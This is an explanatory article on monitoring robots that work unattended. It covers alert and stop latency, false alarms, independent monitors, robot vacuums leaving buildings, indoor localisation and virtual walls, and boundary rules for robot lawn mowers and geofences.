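# Monitoring Robots That Operate Without a Human Present

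## What it means to monitor a robot that nobody is watching

Service robots clean, mow, carry or fetch outside factories, in places that people also use. The most familiar is the household vacuum. Others include lawn mowers, pavement delivery robots, hospital carts and, more recently, humanoids for the home. They do much of their work unwatched. For example, an owner starts the vacuum and leaves for the day, or a mower runs behind a hedge while the family is indoors. Software then has to detect problems, and the people responsible for the robot know only what that software detects, sends and stores.

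A robot operates unattended when it moves or acts with no one nearby watching it. Someone may still be connected remotely, and it matters a good deal whether anyone is and how they are connected.

### Who is connected

In the simplest case, nobody monitors the robot while it runs, and its owner finds out what happened after coming home, or never. In other cases, a remote supervisor receives information from the robot and can give it limited orders. The supervisor may do other things until an alert arrives, or may watch the camera feeds for the whole shift. In *Attune*, a study of where robot operators look and why, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) likewise distinguish continuous monitoring from "manage-by-exception" work, in which the operator responds to alerts.

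Having robots alert a person only when they need help is cheap because one person can cover many machines. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines remote assistance as "event-driven" help for a vehicle that meets a situation it cannot manage; *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes the definition in full. The arrangement assumes that the vehicle's software can detect that it is in trouble, and if it doesn't, nobody is alerted. Developers still rely on such alerts. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) surveyed people who build autonomous systems and found that notifying a human operator was the most common way of handling a violation or error, at 30%, compared with 20% for handing control to the operator.

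Someone who watches a robot continuously can still miss a problem if the robot keeps moving, because it looks as if it is working. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnel systems, and were asked to give it a new waypoint when they thought it was in difficulty. In three of the tunnel systems, the robot ended up visibly stuck. In the fourth, it kept driving, but at a junction it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one, and only a few participants noticed and corrected this. The participants had only one robot to watch and knew that something might go wrong, so their task was easier than monitoring several feeds over a long shift.

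Operators who see a failure also may not act on it. In pilot trials for *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (2024), remote operators listened to an automated conversation and could take over whenever they felt it was breaking down. Nearly half never did, even through long silences. Most participants in the tunnel study said they would rather have the robot ask for help, which is understandable but means going back from continuous watching to relying on alerts.

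### What the robot may do

A monitor needs to compare the robot's behaviour with what the robot is permitted to do. Checking that it is in its authorised area (the places where the owner, the operator, the maker or the law allows it to be) is not enough, because a robot can exceed its permission without leaving that area.

In *The STRANDS Project*, Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2017) ran mobile robots in offices and in a home for elderly people, with permissions that covered time as well as place and task. They marked parts of the map as no-go zones, gave every task a location, a time window and a maximum duration, and typically let the robots work only during office hours. Under those hours, a robot checking a fire exit at midnight would be doing a permitted task in a permitted place, but at the wrong time.

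*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to justify putting robots with learned behaviour into use, adds the tools the robot carries, its payload, the kinds of object it may handle, how close people may come, the state of its communications and the supervision it has. The survey rejects labels such as "indoor operation" as too broad. One consequence is that if a robot's permission assumes that a remote supervisor can reach it, losing the connection puts the robot outside its permission, even if it has not moved.

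Data needs to be monitored separately, because checks on position, time and task won't catch its misuse. A vacuum with a camera may clean the bedroom at the agreed hour, as its owner asked, while its pictures go to someone with no right to see them. The survey's principle of least privilege, under which each user, service and robot gets only the capabilities its role requires, extends naturally to video feeds and floor plans.

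### The monitoring chain

Monitoring has six steps, and a fault in one usually spoils the later ones. The monitored robot might, for example, be a vacuum that is allowed to clean a flat but not to go out onto the landing.

1. Sense. The robot measures wheel turns, distances to walls, images and battery charge, and from some of these it computes its localisation, the estimate of its own position. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) lists the ordinary ways in which this goes wrong, among them dropped camera frames, drift in the motion sensor and timestamps that do not match. With enough drift, the estimate puts the vacuum in the hall while the machine is on the landing.

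2. Compare. Software checks the estimate against a stored version of what is permitted, here a map with a line across the front door. If nobody drew the line, or the map dates from before the furniture moved, a perfectly correct position triggers nothing.

3. Decide. One odd reading proves little, so the monitor needs a rule for when a deviation counts and what follows. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* asks that each monitored condition come with its signal and update rate, its threshold, a response with a deadline, and the person or system with the authority to resolve it. A threshold with no response attached produces a number on a screen.

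4. Alert. The robot sends a message to someone. The Wi-Fi may be down, the phone may be on silent, or the owner may have had so many alerts that week that this one goes unread. A heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence is itself the alarm, covers a dead robot or a dead connection, provided that something at the other end is counting the beats.

5. Stop. If this step fails, the owner receives an accurate message about a robot that is still driving away. A halt can also work mechanically and still be the wrong outcome. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) discusses automated cars whose failures left first responders to obtain remote assistance or to disable the self-driving system by hand. What the designer wants is a safe stop, a halt in a position and state that create no new danger, and the top of a dark staircase does not qualify.

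6. Record. A log is a stored, time-stamped account of what the robot sensed, decided and did. It has to run through all the other steps, because without it the incident may end well and still leave nobody able to find out which step failed.

### How far the robot gets

Each step takes time, and the robot keeps moving meanwhile. The figures here are illustrative and describe no particular product. A robot drives at 1 m/s and crosses its limit just after the monitor has taken a reading. It takes 1 second until the next reading, 2 seconds to confirm that the crossing is real and 1 second to come to rest. Counting full speed to the end, which slightly overstates the braking distance:

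1 m/s × (1 s + 2 s + 1 s) = 4 m past the limit.

Now suppose that the robot does not stop by itself and waits for a person's order. The message takes 1 second and the person takes 30:

1 m/s × (1 s + 2 s + 1 s + 30 s + 1 s) = 35 m past the limit.

Better sensors barely reduce the second figure. Sampling ten times as often cuts only 0.9 m from the 35 m. If nobody is connected and the robot has no rule for stopping by itself, only the battery and the terrain limit the total. At this speed, the robot would travel 3.6 km in an hour.

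The 30 seconds are an assumption, but a remote operator has a lot to do in that time. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) draws the sequence from expert interviews: the operator waits, receives a notification, checks and confirms it, connects to the vehicle, assesses the situation, and only then sends a command. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviewed how long drivers already sitting in a partly automated car take to resume control. Mean times in the studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. A remote supervisor has much more to do before taking control, and *Introducing ROADS* (2025) lists both communication delay and the time people need to reorient themselves as limits on remote control.

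It is better for a robot to stop first and ask a person afterwards. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, describe a driverless trolley in Bryan, Texas, that halts for a pedestrian or an object in the road and restarts once a person in a call centre authorises it. Under that rule, the illustrative robot stops 4 m past its limit however long the person takes to answer. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly assigns fast physical hazards to automatic protection on the robot, and leaves people the ambiguous cases that allow time to think.

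### False alarms and missed detections

The 2 seconds of confirmation in the example help prevent false alarms, which are alarms raised when there is no failure or breach. A missed detection is a failure or breach that raises no alarm. A monitor that reacts to every stray reading will produce many false alarms, while one that waits for overwhelming evidence will miss failures and breaches or report them late. Moving the alarm threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires better information.

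False alarms are hard to count. *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) points out that if an alarm leads someone to intervene and no failure follows, the alarm was not necessarily false. Someone has to establish independently whether the robot would have failed without the intervention.

*RoboMonitor* (2026) follows a robot's progress through a task and starts a recovery when the task goes off course. In 40 trials of a real packing job, it detected 15 of 18 failures and never triggered a recovery without cause. That is a good result, but zero false triggers in 40 trials is still statistically compatible with a false trigger rate of about 7%, or one every two weeks for a robot that does one job a day.

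Leaving a robot unattended changes the consequences of missed detections and false alarms. Somebody in the room often corrects a missed detection because they see the robot heading for the door. When the room is empty, the monitor is the last safeguard. Each false alarm that brings the owner home for nothing makes them a little less likely to respond to the next alert.

### Failures that the robot does not report

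*Execution Monitoring for Long-Term Autonomous Mobile Robots in Outdoor Scenarios* (Bohne and Kisliuk, 2023) considers a farm robot that inspects plants for long periods on its own, and sorts its failures into three classes. A contingency is a problem that the robot recognises and solves. A catastrophe is one that it recognises, cannot solve, and reports to an operator. The third class, which the paper does not name but which could reasonably be called unrecognised failure, covers problems that the robot does not recognise and so can neither solve nor report.

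A low battery can fall into any of the three classes. If the robot has too little charge to finish the plan but can still reach its base, it goes back, recharges and carries on, which makes the low battery a contingency. If it can no longer reach the base, it calls the operator and shuts down. If nothing checks the battery against the plan, the robot runs out of power in the field without anyone being alerted, which is an unrecognised failure. A robot without any monitoring has only unrecognised failures, and the DFKI software is meant to move as many problems as possible into the other two classes.

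Bohne and Kisliuk tested the software in ten simulated episodes of about five hours each, injecting an average of 13.75 random faults per episode. The software gave the expected response in 95.89% of cases. The errors included some false alarms about localisation and two missed detections. Both misses involved the same fault, a mismatch between the distances measured by the wheels and by satellite positioning, and Bohne and Kisliuk attribute them to an imperfect simulation of that fault. A bigger limitation is that they only included faults that monitoring methods could detect. The 95.89% therefore measures how reliably the software catches foreseen failures and doesn't estimate how many unforeseen ones would occur in a real field.

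A monitoring system that relies on the robot's own reports cannot detect unrecognised failures. Telemetry, the data a robot sends out while it runs, shows normal values because the robot computes them from the same mistaken estimate. The heartbeat signal keeps arriving, and the log entries place the vacuum in the hall with no sign of uncertainty. An on-demand supervisor receives no request for help, and so cannot tell whether the robot is working properly or lost.

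Aviation has long dealt with this problem. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an entry in the European Space Agency's online encyclopedia of satellite navigation, defines hazardously misleading information as the state in which a navigation system counts as available even though its position error has passed the limit at which it should warn users. It defines the time to alert as the longest allowed interval between the system going out of tolerance and the warning. According to the entry, engineers commonly assign the check to a mechanism completely independent of the parts it checks.

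### A second opinion from the same eyes

Many so-called safety monitors are only partly independent of the robot they monitor. In self-reporting, the evidence that the robot is behaving properly comes from its own sensors and software, whereas independent monitoring uses evidence that does not pass through them.

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a separate safety program for a nuclear inspection robot. Its only function is to stop the robot when an obstacle comes within 5 cm. It runs in different software from the navigation system and can override the navigation system's speed commands. In laboratory tests with cones and barrels, some of which the team moved while the robot was driving, it stopped the robot every time. But the prototype shares the navigation system's computing hardware and gets its distances from the same laser scanner. If the scanner doesn't register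 an object, neither program will brake for it. *Safe-ROS* recommends separate processors and redundant sensors for a final version.

Their formal proof has the same limit. The team verified that whenever the safety program believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes that it has stopped. This guarantees the program's logic but not the accuracy of its beliefs, so the proof still holds when a bad scan makes a belief wrong. The proof also sets no deadline for "eventually", because the verification tool could not express one.

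Engineers call a fault that defeats both a system and its safeguard a common cause failure. To avoid this, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) has designers analyse whether the sensor and the guard are separate enough. For a household robot vacuum, the remedy can be as simple as a contact sensor on the front door or a tracking tag with its own battery and radio. Either could show that the vacuum has reached the landing while its own map still has it in the hall. These devices can fail too, but they are unlikely to fail for the same reason and at the same time as the vacuum's localisation.

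## The hotel robot vacuum that left the building

One Thursday in January 2022, a robot vacuum at a Travelodge in north Cambridge drove out of the front door and kept going. BBC News' *Robot vacuum cleaner escapes from Cambridge Travelodge* quotes the hotel's assistant manager, who wrote that the robots normally sense the lip at the entrance and turn around. Staff took about 15 minutes to notice it was gone. They searched for it without success and appealed on social media for its return. On Friday afternoon, a hotel cleaner tidying the front drive found it under a hedge. The BBC report doesn't mention any alert from the robot or any log.

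The cause remains unclear. GovTech's *How did a Roomba manage to escape a hotel?* leaves open whether the sensors missed the lip or something else interfered. Mogg, in *Roomba fails in bold attempt at great escape from hotel*, could not establish whether a flat battery or a clog of leaves had stopped the robot. It was probably not a Roomba, iRobot's brand, though both articles call it one. Travelodge's *It’s a UK First* (2022), a press release from two months later, describes 7,500 vacuums that the company developed with KILLIS, a Sheffield maker of cleaning equipment.

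The press release also helps explain why nobody noticed the robot was missing for 15 minutes. Each housekeeper has a robot and does other tasks while it vacuums. With an average of 12 robots per hotel and nobody assigned to watch them, one missing machine is easy to overlook.

None of the reports gives the robot's speed. At an illustrative 0.3 m/s, the furthest it could have travelled before anyone noticed is:

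0.3 m/s × 15 min × 60 s/min = 270 m.

This assumes a straight path without obstacles, and a hedge by the hotel's drive suggests a much shorter trip. But staff who start searching after 15 minutes don't know that, so their search area would be a circle with a radius of 270 m. It would cover about 23 hectares and include part of the A14, the trunk road beside the hotel. The search area grows with the square of the delay, so after one minute the radius would have been 18 m and the area about 0.1 hectares.

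### Other exits

In February 2023, people filmed a robot called Marty rolling through the car park of a Giant supermarket in Hellertown, Pennsylvania. Employees pushed it back inside, and a spokesperson joked that it had been on a fresh-air break. Marty patrols the aisles looking for spills and empty shelves. *Watch a Badger Technologies robot wander out of a grocery store* (Wessling, 2023) reports that its maker, Badger Technologies, equips its robots with high-resolution cameras and a rotating lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). Good sensors alone evidently don't keep a robot indoors. Badger Technologies had not answered Wessling's request for comment by publication.

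FOX 10 Phoenix's *Supermarket robot escapes store* calls this the first known runaway among the robots in Giant's 172 stores. An uncorroborated reader comment under Hackaday's article describes an earlier case in which a robot left a Stop & Shop in Simsbury, Connecticut, and seemed lost in the car park.

Stories about household vacuums are also anecdotal, and mostly come from viral posts. Upworthy's *Ring camera solves the hilarious mystery of woman's lost robot vacuum* describes an owner who left her door open while moving Christmas decorations and couldn't find her Roomba for two days, until she saw it leaving in her doorbell camera's footage. The Daily Dot adds that its battery ran out soon after it got outside. Seniors Discount Club reposted an Australian owner's story that his vacuum left its mapped area through the open front door and was hit by a car. In April 2026, Focus Malaysia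 covered a video of a vacuum on a public road, and nobody could identify its owner. These posts can't show how often robots get out, since an uneventful exit rarely goes viral.

### How an indoor robot estimates its position

Robot vacuums have no GPS receiver, as BGR's *10 Common Mistakes Robot Vacuum Owners Should Try To Avoid* points out, and they work under a roof anyway. They start from wheel odometry, which means counting wheel turns and adding up the resulting movements. For a robot with two driven wheels, each small step gives:

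distance travelled = (right wheel distance + left wheel distance) / 2

change of heading, in radians = (right wheel distance − left wheel distance) / gap between the wheels.

But a wheel can turn without moving the robot. If the wheels are 25 cm apart and one slips by 2 cm, the heading estimate is wrong by 0.02 / 0.25 = 0.08 radians, or about 4.6 degrees. After another 10 m in a straight line, the position estimate is wrong by about 80 cm, roughly the width of a doorway. The robot can't detect this error from its wheel data, and the next slip adds to it.

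Wheels slip a lot on ordinary floors. *Autonomous Robot for Disaster Mapping and Victim Localization* (2024) found that carpet made its robot's wheel sensors record movement incorrectly. Dreame's *Troubleshooting How to Solve Positioning Failure* warns that wheels slip on wet floors, and advises owners to set the lowest water output on tiles, since a mopping robot wets its own path. *Mobile Robot Localization via Indoor Positioning System and Odometry Fusion* (2025) measured a robot's odometry and found that it had drifted far from the true path by the end of the run. Fixed indoor beacons gave jumpier readings, but their errors did not accumulate.

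Most homes have no such beacons, so better vacuums correct the drift by comparing laser or camera readings with a stored map. A common method is Monte Carlo localisation, also called a particle filter. The software keeps many guesses about the robot's position and heading, and moves each one by the distance and turn measured by odometry. It then works out what the laser would measure from each guess, compares this with the actual reading, discards the guesses that fit badly and copies those that fit well. The guesses keep following the robot as long as some of them are near the truth.

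Drop and bump sensors need no map or known position, so they keep working when the robot is lost. A drop sensor typically shines infrared light at the floor and checks for a reflection, while a bump sensor is a switch behind the bumper. Turning at an entrance lip sounds like a response to one of these sensors, although the BBC does not name it. Because they respond to physical features, they cannot detect a level doorway. They can also miss a lip they should have sensed or report a drop that isn't there. *My Robot Vacuum Cleaner is Afraid of Sunshine* (Eden, 2021) describes a vacuum that stopped after two minutes and reported a problem with a cliff while on a flat floor in a patch of sunlight.

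### Virtual walls and no-go zones

An owner can forbid an area by drawing a line or a box on the map in the robot's app. *Interactive restriction of a mobile robot’s workspace in a smart home environment* defines such a virtual border as a triple V = (P, s, δ). P is a chain of points on the floor plan that forms the border, s is a point showing which side the owner means, and δ is the occupancy probability to give that side. The map is a grid in which each cell holds the probability that something solid occupies it. The software writes δ into the cells on the forbidden side, so the route planner avoids them as it would avoid furniture.

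The physical location of a virtual wall therefore depends on the robot's estimate of its own position. If that estimate lags 80 cm behind the robot's true position on the way to the door, the robot crosses the threshold and drives up to 80 cm past the wall's intended location before it turns.

Makers know about this weakness. yeedi's *The robot passes through a virtual no-go area during cleaning?* says that a robot searching for its charger will not avoid a virtual wall when its positioning is inaccurate or has failed. Roborock tells S6 MaxV owners not to use no-go zones to keep the robot out of hazardous areas, and warns that moving the robot or changing the home may erase the zones. Tapo's *How to set blocked areas using No-Go Zones and Virtual Wall*, by contrast, recommends a virtual wall to keep the robot away from dangers such as stairs. Roborock's advice is safer, because the wall fails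 when the robot is lost, leaving only the drop sensor to protect it from the stairs.

Magnetic strips and infrared beacons also mark borders without localisation. *Interactive restriction of a mobile robot’s workspace in a smart home environment* rejects them as intrusive and limited to certain shapes. Those drawbacks hardly matter at a front door, which needs one short, straight, fixed line.

### The kidnapped robot problem

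Roboticists use the term "kidnapped robot problem" for what happens when someone moves a robot that has been tracking its position correctly. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it as a robot ending up in an unknown place without its sensors or localisation software registering the move. Finding the robot's position is then harder than starting with no estimate, because the software already assigns high probability to the wrong position. In a particle filter, all the guesses about position cluster around the old location, and if none is near the new one, discarding the worst guesses doesn't help.

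One remedy is to scatter random guesses across the map whenever the readings stop matching it. *Monte Carlo-Based Indoor UAV Localization in Dynamic Environments* (2026) tested this on a simulated drone that jumped to another location in a two-room office. The filter with random guesses recovered in 2.9 seconds, compared with 16.9 for the standard filter.

Finding a robot's position is harder in real rooms. For *Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling*, Bilevich, Buber and Halperin (2026) fitted a lidar to an iRobot Create 3, a small wheeled research robot, and carried it to ten places in each of three environments. People stood nearby, and the team moved some of the furniture. A widely used Monte Carlo program found the new position in 7 of 10 placements in a 20 m² laboratory, 2 of 10 in a 70 m² flat and none on a 600 m² office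 floor. When it succeeded, it took about a minute on average. The team also told the program to search the whole map as soon as they put the robot down, which is help that an unattended robot would not get.

Their own method uses the map's geometry to compute every position that fits 16 distance readings. It succeeded in all 30 placements and took 12.3 seconds on average in the flat. The result is encouraging, but the team that ran the comparison also designed the winning method.

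However, all 30 placements were on the map. A robot in a car park has no correct position on its indoor map, so a search of the map will either fail or match the robot to the indoor spot that looks most similar. In the second case, the app shows the robot in a corridor.

When a robot rolls out of a door instead of being carried, its wheels stay on the ground and its odometry continues without a break, so its position estimate may be accurate and place it two metres beyond the door. If the software treats unmapped floor as more floor to clean and nobody has marked the doorway as a boundary, accurate localisation will not stop the robot.

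### How an exit could be detected

The fastest check is for the robot to compare its readings with the map, which could raise an alarm within seconds of a mismatch. This doesn't work if the robot has no map or adds new floor to its map as it goes. It also produces false alarms when furniture moves or a crowd blocks the view of the walls. Sensor faults can also cause false alarms. In *Autonomous Robot for Disaster Mapping and Victim Localization*, a loose circuit board carrying the motion sensor sent the position estimate far outside the map while the robot was still inside it.

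A contact sensor can detect that a door is open but not that a robot has gone through it, and a hotel's front door opens all day. A beacon that detects the robot itself suits a hotel better. In a home, a contact sensor could pause cleaning whenever the front door is open, which would have worked for both the Christmas-decorations Roomba and the Australian vacuum. Neither device detects an exit through another door, and both stop working when their batteries die.

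Loss of the local wireless network is easy to monitor because the robot's heartbeat already travels over it, but the signal extends outside the building. Suppose it reaches 20 m past the door and the monitor waits for 60 seconds of silence before raising an alarm. At 0.3 m/s, the robot takes 67 seconds to leave coverage, so the alarm comes after about 127 seconds, when the robot is 38 m away. That is far better than 270 m. However, a robot that stops before leaving coverage never triggers the alarm, and the one under the hedge by the hotel drive may have stopped within range. Router restarts and dead spots under beds would cause false alarms.

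An alarm for a missed return to the dock detects any kind of exit if the robot stays out, but only after a delay. Roombas typically return about every 90 minutes while cleaning, according to Digital Trends, and in that time a robot moving at 0.3 m/s could cover 1,620 m if its battery lasted. The Travelodge vacuums have a large battery for cleaning many rooms on one charge and return to their docks at the end of a shift, so a docking check would probably have been slower than the staff were. The check also can't distinguish a robot in the street from one behind a closed bedroom door, and it raises no alarm if a robot leaves the building and returns to its dock on time.

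### What current robots report to their owners

Household robots do report some of these failures. Matter, a smart-home standard used by many manufacturers, defines error states for robot vacuums, and Google's *RvcOperationalStateTrait.ErrorStateEnum* lists 20 values as of June 2026. Eight concern bins, water tanks and mop pads. Others cover a robot that is stuck, has an obscured navigation sensor, cannot reach its target area or cannot find its charging dock. None of the values indicates that the robot has lost its position or left its map. Robots may also fail to send the error states that are defined. In the forum thread *[matter] Robotic Vacuum Cleaner (RVC) Error State*, one user reports that his robot's error value never changed, even in a recording he made during a fault.

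Makers' apps can be more specific. Dreame's robots indicate a positioning failure, and the remedy is for the owner to put the robot back on its base by hand. TP-Link's RV30 has a "Failed to locate" error. In a 2025 complaint, *RV30 constantly gets error, "Failed to locate" and returns to charge base*, an owner, Ricliz, describes a robot that then set off for its dock and did not find it. This is one owner's experience, but Xiaomi also lists failure to recharge as a consequence of failed positioning.

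Docking failures produce clearer messages. For eufy's E25 and E28 robots, *What should I do if the app displays an error message* (2025) describes an app alert that the robot failed to return to its station. The robot can also announce that it is returning to its starting point, and eufy's *What should I do if my E25/E28 robot emits an audible error* lists likely causes, including a closed door, a station without power and a dirty infrared lens. iRobot's *Roomba® Essentials* page gives Error 18 a similar meaning. An owner who receives one of these messages at work would reasonably suspect that a closed door had blocked the robot before suspecting that it had left through an open one.

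A spoken warning is useless in an empty house, and an app alert needs a connection that a robot outside may no longer have. *Robot Vacuum*, riddix's guide to connecting vacuums to Apple Home, explains that the "locate" command plays a sound on the robot. The command therefore needs both a connection and someone close enough to hear the sound. It can help an owner find a vacuum under the sofa, but not one in the street with a flat battery.

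## Robot lawn mowers and the detection of a crossed boundary

A robot lawn mower is easier to keep inside its authorised area than the hotel's vacuum because someone has deliberately marked the edge of that area, and because the mower works under the open sky, where it can receive satellite signals. Since the mower has spinning blades, its safety standard limits how far past the edge it may go. Makers mark the edge either with a wire around the lawn or with coordinates stored in software.

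### A wire around the lawn

The owner lays a wire in a loop, on the grass or a few centimetres under it, and connects both ends to a signal generator, usually in the charging station. The generator sends a pulsed current through the wire, and coils in the mower pick up the magnetic field that the current produces. Near a long, straight stretch of wire, the vertical part of the field is:

B = μ₀ × I × x / (2π × (x² + h²))

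Here I is the current, x is the mower's horizontal position relative to the wire, h is the coil's height above the wire and μ₀ is a physical constant. As the coil passes over the wire, x changes sign and so does B. The mower's software compares the sign with the known pattern of the pulses to determine whether the mower is inside or outside the boundary. The sign changes directly above the wire however strong the current is, so a mower that has lost track of its position on the lawn will still turn there.

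A broken wire is also easy to detect. If a spade cuts the loop, the field disappears, and the mower can treat the lost signal as a fault, just as a monitor treats a missing heartbeat. However, the wire takes work to lay and repair, and it cannot help locate a mower that has left the area, for example after a theft.

### Satellite positioning and the reference station

A satellite receiver measures how long signals from several satellites take to arrive and converts the times into distances. With four satellites, it can solve for its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. The signals travel at the speed of light, so a timing error of 10 nanoseconds changes a distance by 3 m. The atmosphere slows the signals by varying amounts, and the satellites' clocks and published orbits are slightly off. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*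 (Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues) lists further problems that several navigation systems share: weakened signals, shadowing by obstacles, and multipath, in which a signal bounces off a surface and so travels further than the direct route. A cheap receiver is typically off by a few metres in an open garden and can be off by much more beside a house wall.

A reference station removes most of the shared errors. It is a second receiver at a fixed, known position, perhaps on the owner's roof. The atmosphere and the satellites affect both receivers almost equally, so the station can work out the error and transmit a correction to the mower. Centimetre accuracy takes one more step, known as real-time kinematic positioning. The receivers also measure the phase of the carrier wave, which for the main GPS signal has a wavelength of about 19 cm:

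distance = (N + φ) × 19 cm

The receiver can measure φ, the fraction of a wavelength, to about a hundredth of a wavelength, but the software has to infer N, the number of whole wavelengths. The position is accurate to a centimetre or two if N is correct, but an incorrect N puts it off by decimetres or more until the software detects the error.

Corrections don't remove multipath at the mower, because the station receives different reflections. The station can also introduce an error itself. If someone knocks it a metre sideways and nobody updates its stored position, every position the mower computes shifts by a metre, but the readings stay consistent with one another.

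### What the safety standard requires

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the safety standard for battery-powered robot mowers, IEC 60335-2-107. It sells the full text. CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical equipment, has a counterpart, EN 50636-2-107, which it amended to align with the IEC's major changes. The public sample of that amendment, CENELEC's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021), contains the whole clause on the working area. The clause allows either a "perimeter delimiter", such as a wire, or a pre-programmed area, and sets the same limits for both:

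- In automatic mode, the mower must not cross the boundary by more than its own length.
- If someone puts it down outside, it must not operate more than 1 m from the boundary, except under manual control.
- If it loses a signal that it needs to recognise the working area, it may move at most 1 m, and the blades must stop within 5 seconds.

When the signal returns, the mower may resume by itself after its start-up warning. Testers check these requirements in practical trials, then introduce faults into the electronics one at a time. With a fault, the distance and time limits double, but a person must then restart the blades. A boundary wire must also stay within safety extra-low voltage.

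According to a note in IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2020), a mower that runs without a manual controller while someone sets up its working area is not in automatic mode, provided the blades are off. The limits on crossing the boundary therefore don't apply while the mower is learning where the boundary is.

The clause is stricter about a missing signal than a misleading one. If the wire is cut, the limits of 1 m and 5 seconds apply. They don't apply when a satellite signal bounces off a wall, because the signal still arrives. Only the general ban on crossing then applies, and the mower breaks it without detecting that it has. Navigation engineers would call this hazardously misleading information. The clause also doesn't require the mower to alert its owner or record that it crossed. A mower that goes half a metre into the road and stops has complied, and its owner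 may never find out.

IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2021) combines the second edition, from 2017, with amendments from 2020 and 2021. There is no third edition yet. The 2017 edition revised the requirements for the working area and the perimeter delimiter, while IEC's *Amendment 2* (2021) concerns obstruction sensors. A replacement is being drafted under a different number, IEC 62841-4-12. The scope in IEC's *Electric motor-operated hand-held tools, transportable tools and lawn and garden machinery* (2026) raises the maximum battery voltage from 75 V to 250 V, but doesn't show what will happen to the boundary rules.

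### An alarm with two meanings

Satellite positioning is better suited to detecting that someone has taken a mower than to keeping the mower on the lawn. Husqvarna's *Alarm! Outside geofence*, a support page for its Automower range, explains the alarm for a mower that has left its geofence. A thief may have taken the mower, or the owner may be driving it to the dealer for winter storage without having switched off the geofence.

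The same message can appear while the mower is on the lawn. Husqvarna says either the radius and sensitivity need adjusting or the geofence's centre point needs resetting, which can happen where the satellite signal is weak or inconsistent. The second cause makes sense if a bad reading put the centre in the wrong place, because that would shift the whole geofence.

A boundary defined by a centre and a radius is a circle, but few lawns are round. For a lawn of 20 m by 40 m, the smallest circle that includes the corners has a radius of √(10² + 20²) = 22.4 m. Halfway along a long side, this circle extends 12.4 m beyond the grass. That margin is acceptable for detecting theft, because a stolen mower soon travels much further, but it makes the boundary useless for keeping the mower out of a neighbour's flower beds or off a road that runs past the hedge.

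An owner cannot tell from the alarm message whether to call the police or reset the centre of the boundary. After a few false alarms, the owner is likely to increase the radius or lower the sensitivity, and either change delays the alarm when someone steals the mower.

### From a position to an alarm

A geofence that follows the real edge of a lawn needs a polygon (a closed chain of corner points) and software that repeats four steps.

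1. Test whether the position is inside. The usual method draws a ray from the position in any direction and counts how often it crosses the polygon's edges. An odd number means inside and an even number means outside.

2. Find the distance to the boundary. The software computes the distance to the nearest point of every edge, corners included, and keeps the smallest.

3. Predict where the mower could stop. At speed v, with a reaction time t and a braking deceleration a, the stopping distance is:

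s = v × t + v² / (2a)

A mower moving at 0.5 m/s that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s² travels 0.25 m before it starts braking and another 0.125 m before it stops, for a stopping distance of 0.375 m. If wet grass on a slope reduces the braking to 0.25 m/s², the stopping distance increases to 0.75 m. The mower should brake or turn when its distance to the boundary falls to the stopping distance plus an allowance for positioning error.

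4. Confirm the crossing over several consecutive readings before raising an alarm.

If a mower takes one reading per second, waiting for three readings instead of one to confirm a crossing adds 2 seconds. At 0.5 m/s, the mower travels 1 m further in that time. The standard allows it to go no more than one machine length past the boundary, so the added distance alone puts a 70 cm mower over the limit.

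The ray test can also fail when a ray passes exactly through a corner of the boundary. The ray touches two edges there, and a program that counts both will place the mower outside when it is inside. This is rare with real coordinates, but a mower takes so many readings in a season that it could still happen.

### The mulching robot that began outside its own fence

Dumberger, Edlinger and colleagues at the University of Applied Sciences Upper Austria and the University of Würzburg apply these steps to a much larger machine in *Sensor fusion of IMU and GPS for geofencing*. The machine is a tool carrier intended to mulch motorway embankments by itself. The geofence had to keep it away from known obstacles such as trees and ditches and, in the worst case, stop it from driving onto the motorway.

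Their software uses a ray 1 km long to test whether the robot's position is inside the polygon. It also shrinks the polygon to leave a buffer. In a narrow part of the area, the shrunken edges can cross, which would break the inside test. The software therefore looks for edges that intersect and replaces the points between them with the point of intersection. The distance to the boundary can also be used to limit the robot's speed.

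The distance calculation, as the paper describes it, could give a wrong answer. The software looks for the nearest edge whose perpendicular reaches the robot, and checks the corners only if there is no such edge. In an L-shaped area, a robot near the inner corner may be 1.4 m from that corner, but if perpendiculars from two outer edges reach the robot, the software will report the distance to those edges, perhaps 4 m. Comparing the distances to every edge and every corner avoids this error.

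Trees and bridges would block the satellite signals, so the team added an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. Software adds up the accelerations to get a speed and adds up the speeds to get a distance. A Kalman filter, a method that weights each source by its expected error, combines the result with the satellite position. Inertial sensing can cover only short gaps because its errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² would produce a position error of ½ × 0.05 × t² metres after t seconds, which is 0.6 m after 5 seconds and 22.5 m after 30.

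In the laboratory, the team fed the controller synthetic positions and polygons and compared its output with that of a separate implementation. The controller handled convex and concave shapes and removed the overlaps correctly. The team then tested the robot in a meadow with some trees, using an eight-cornered boundary drawn from Google Maps coordinates. When they switched on autonomous operation with the robot at its starting point inside the boundary, it immediately made an emergency stop. The satellite receiver, an inexpensive model that used only GPS and the Russian GLONASS system, had reported a position outside the boundary, about 30 m from the true one. The geofence worked when the team entered the correct position by hand.

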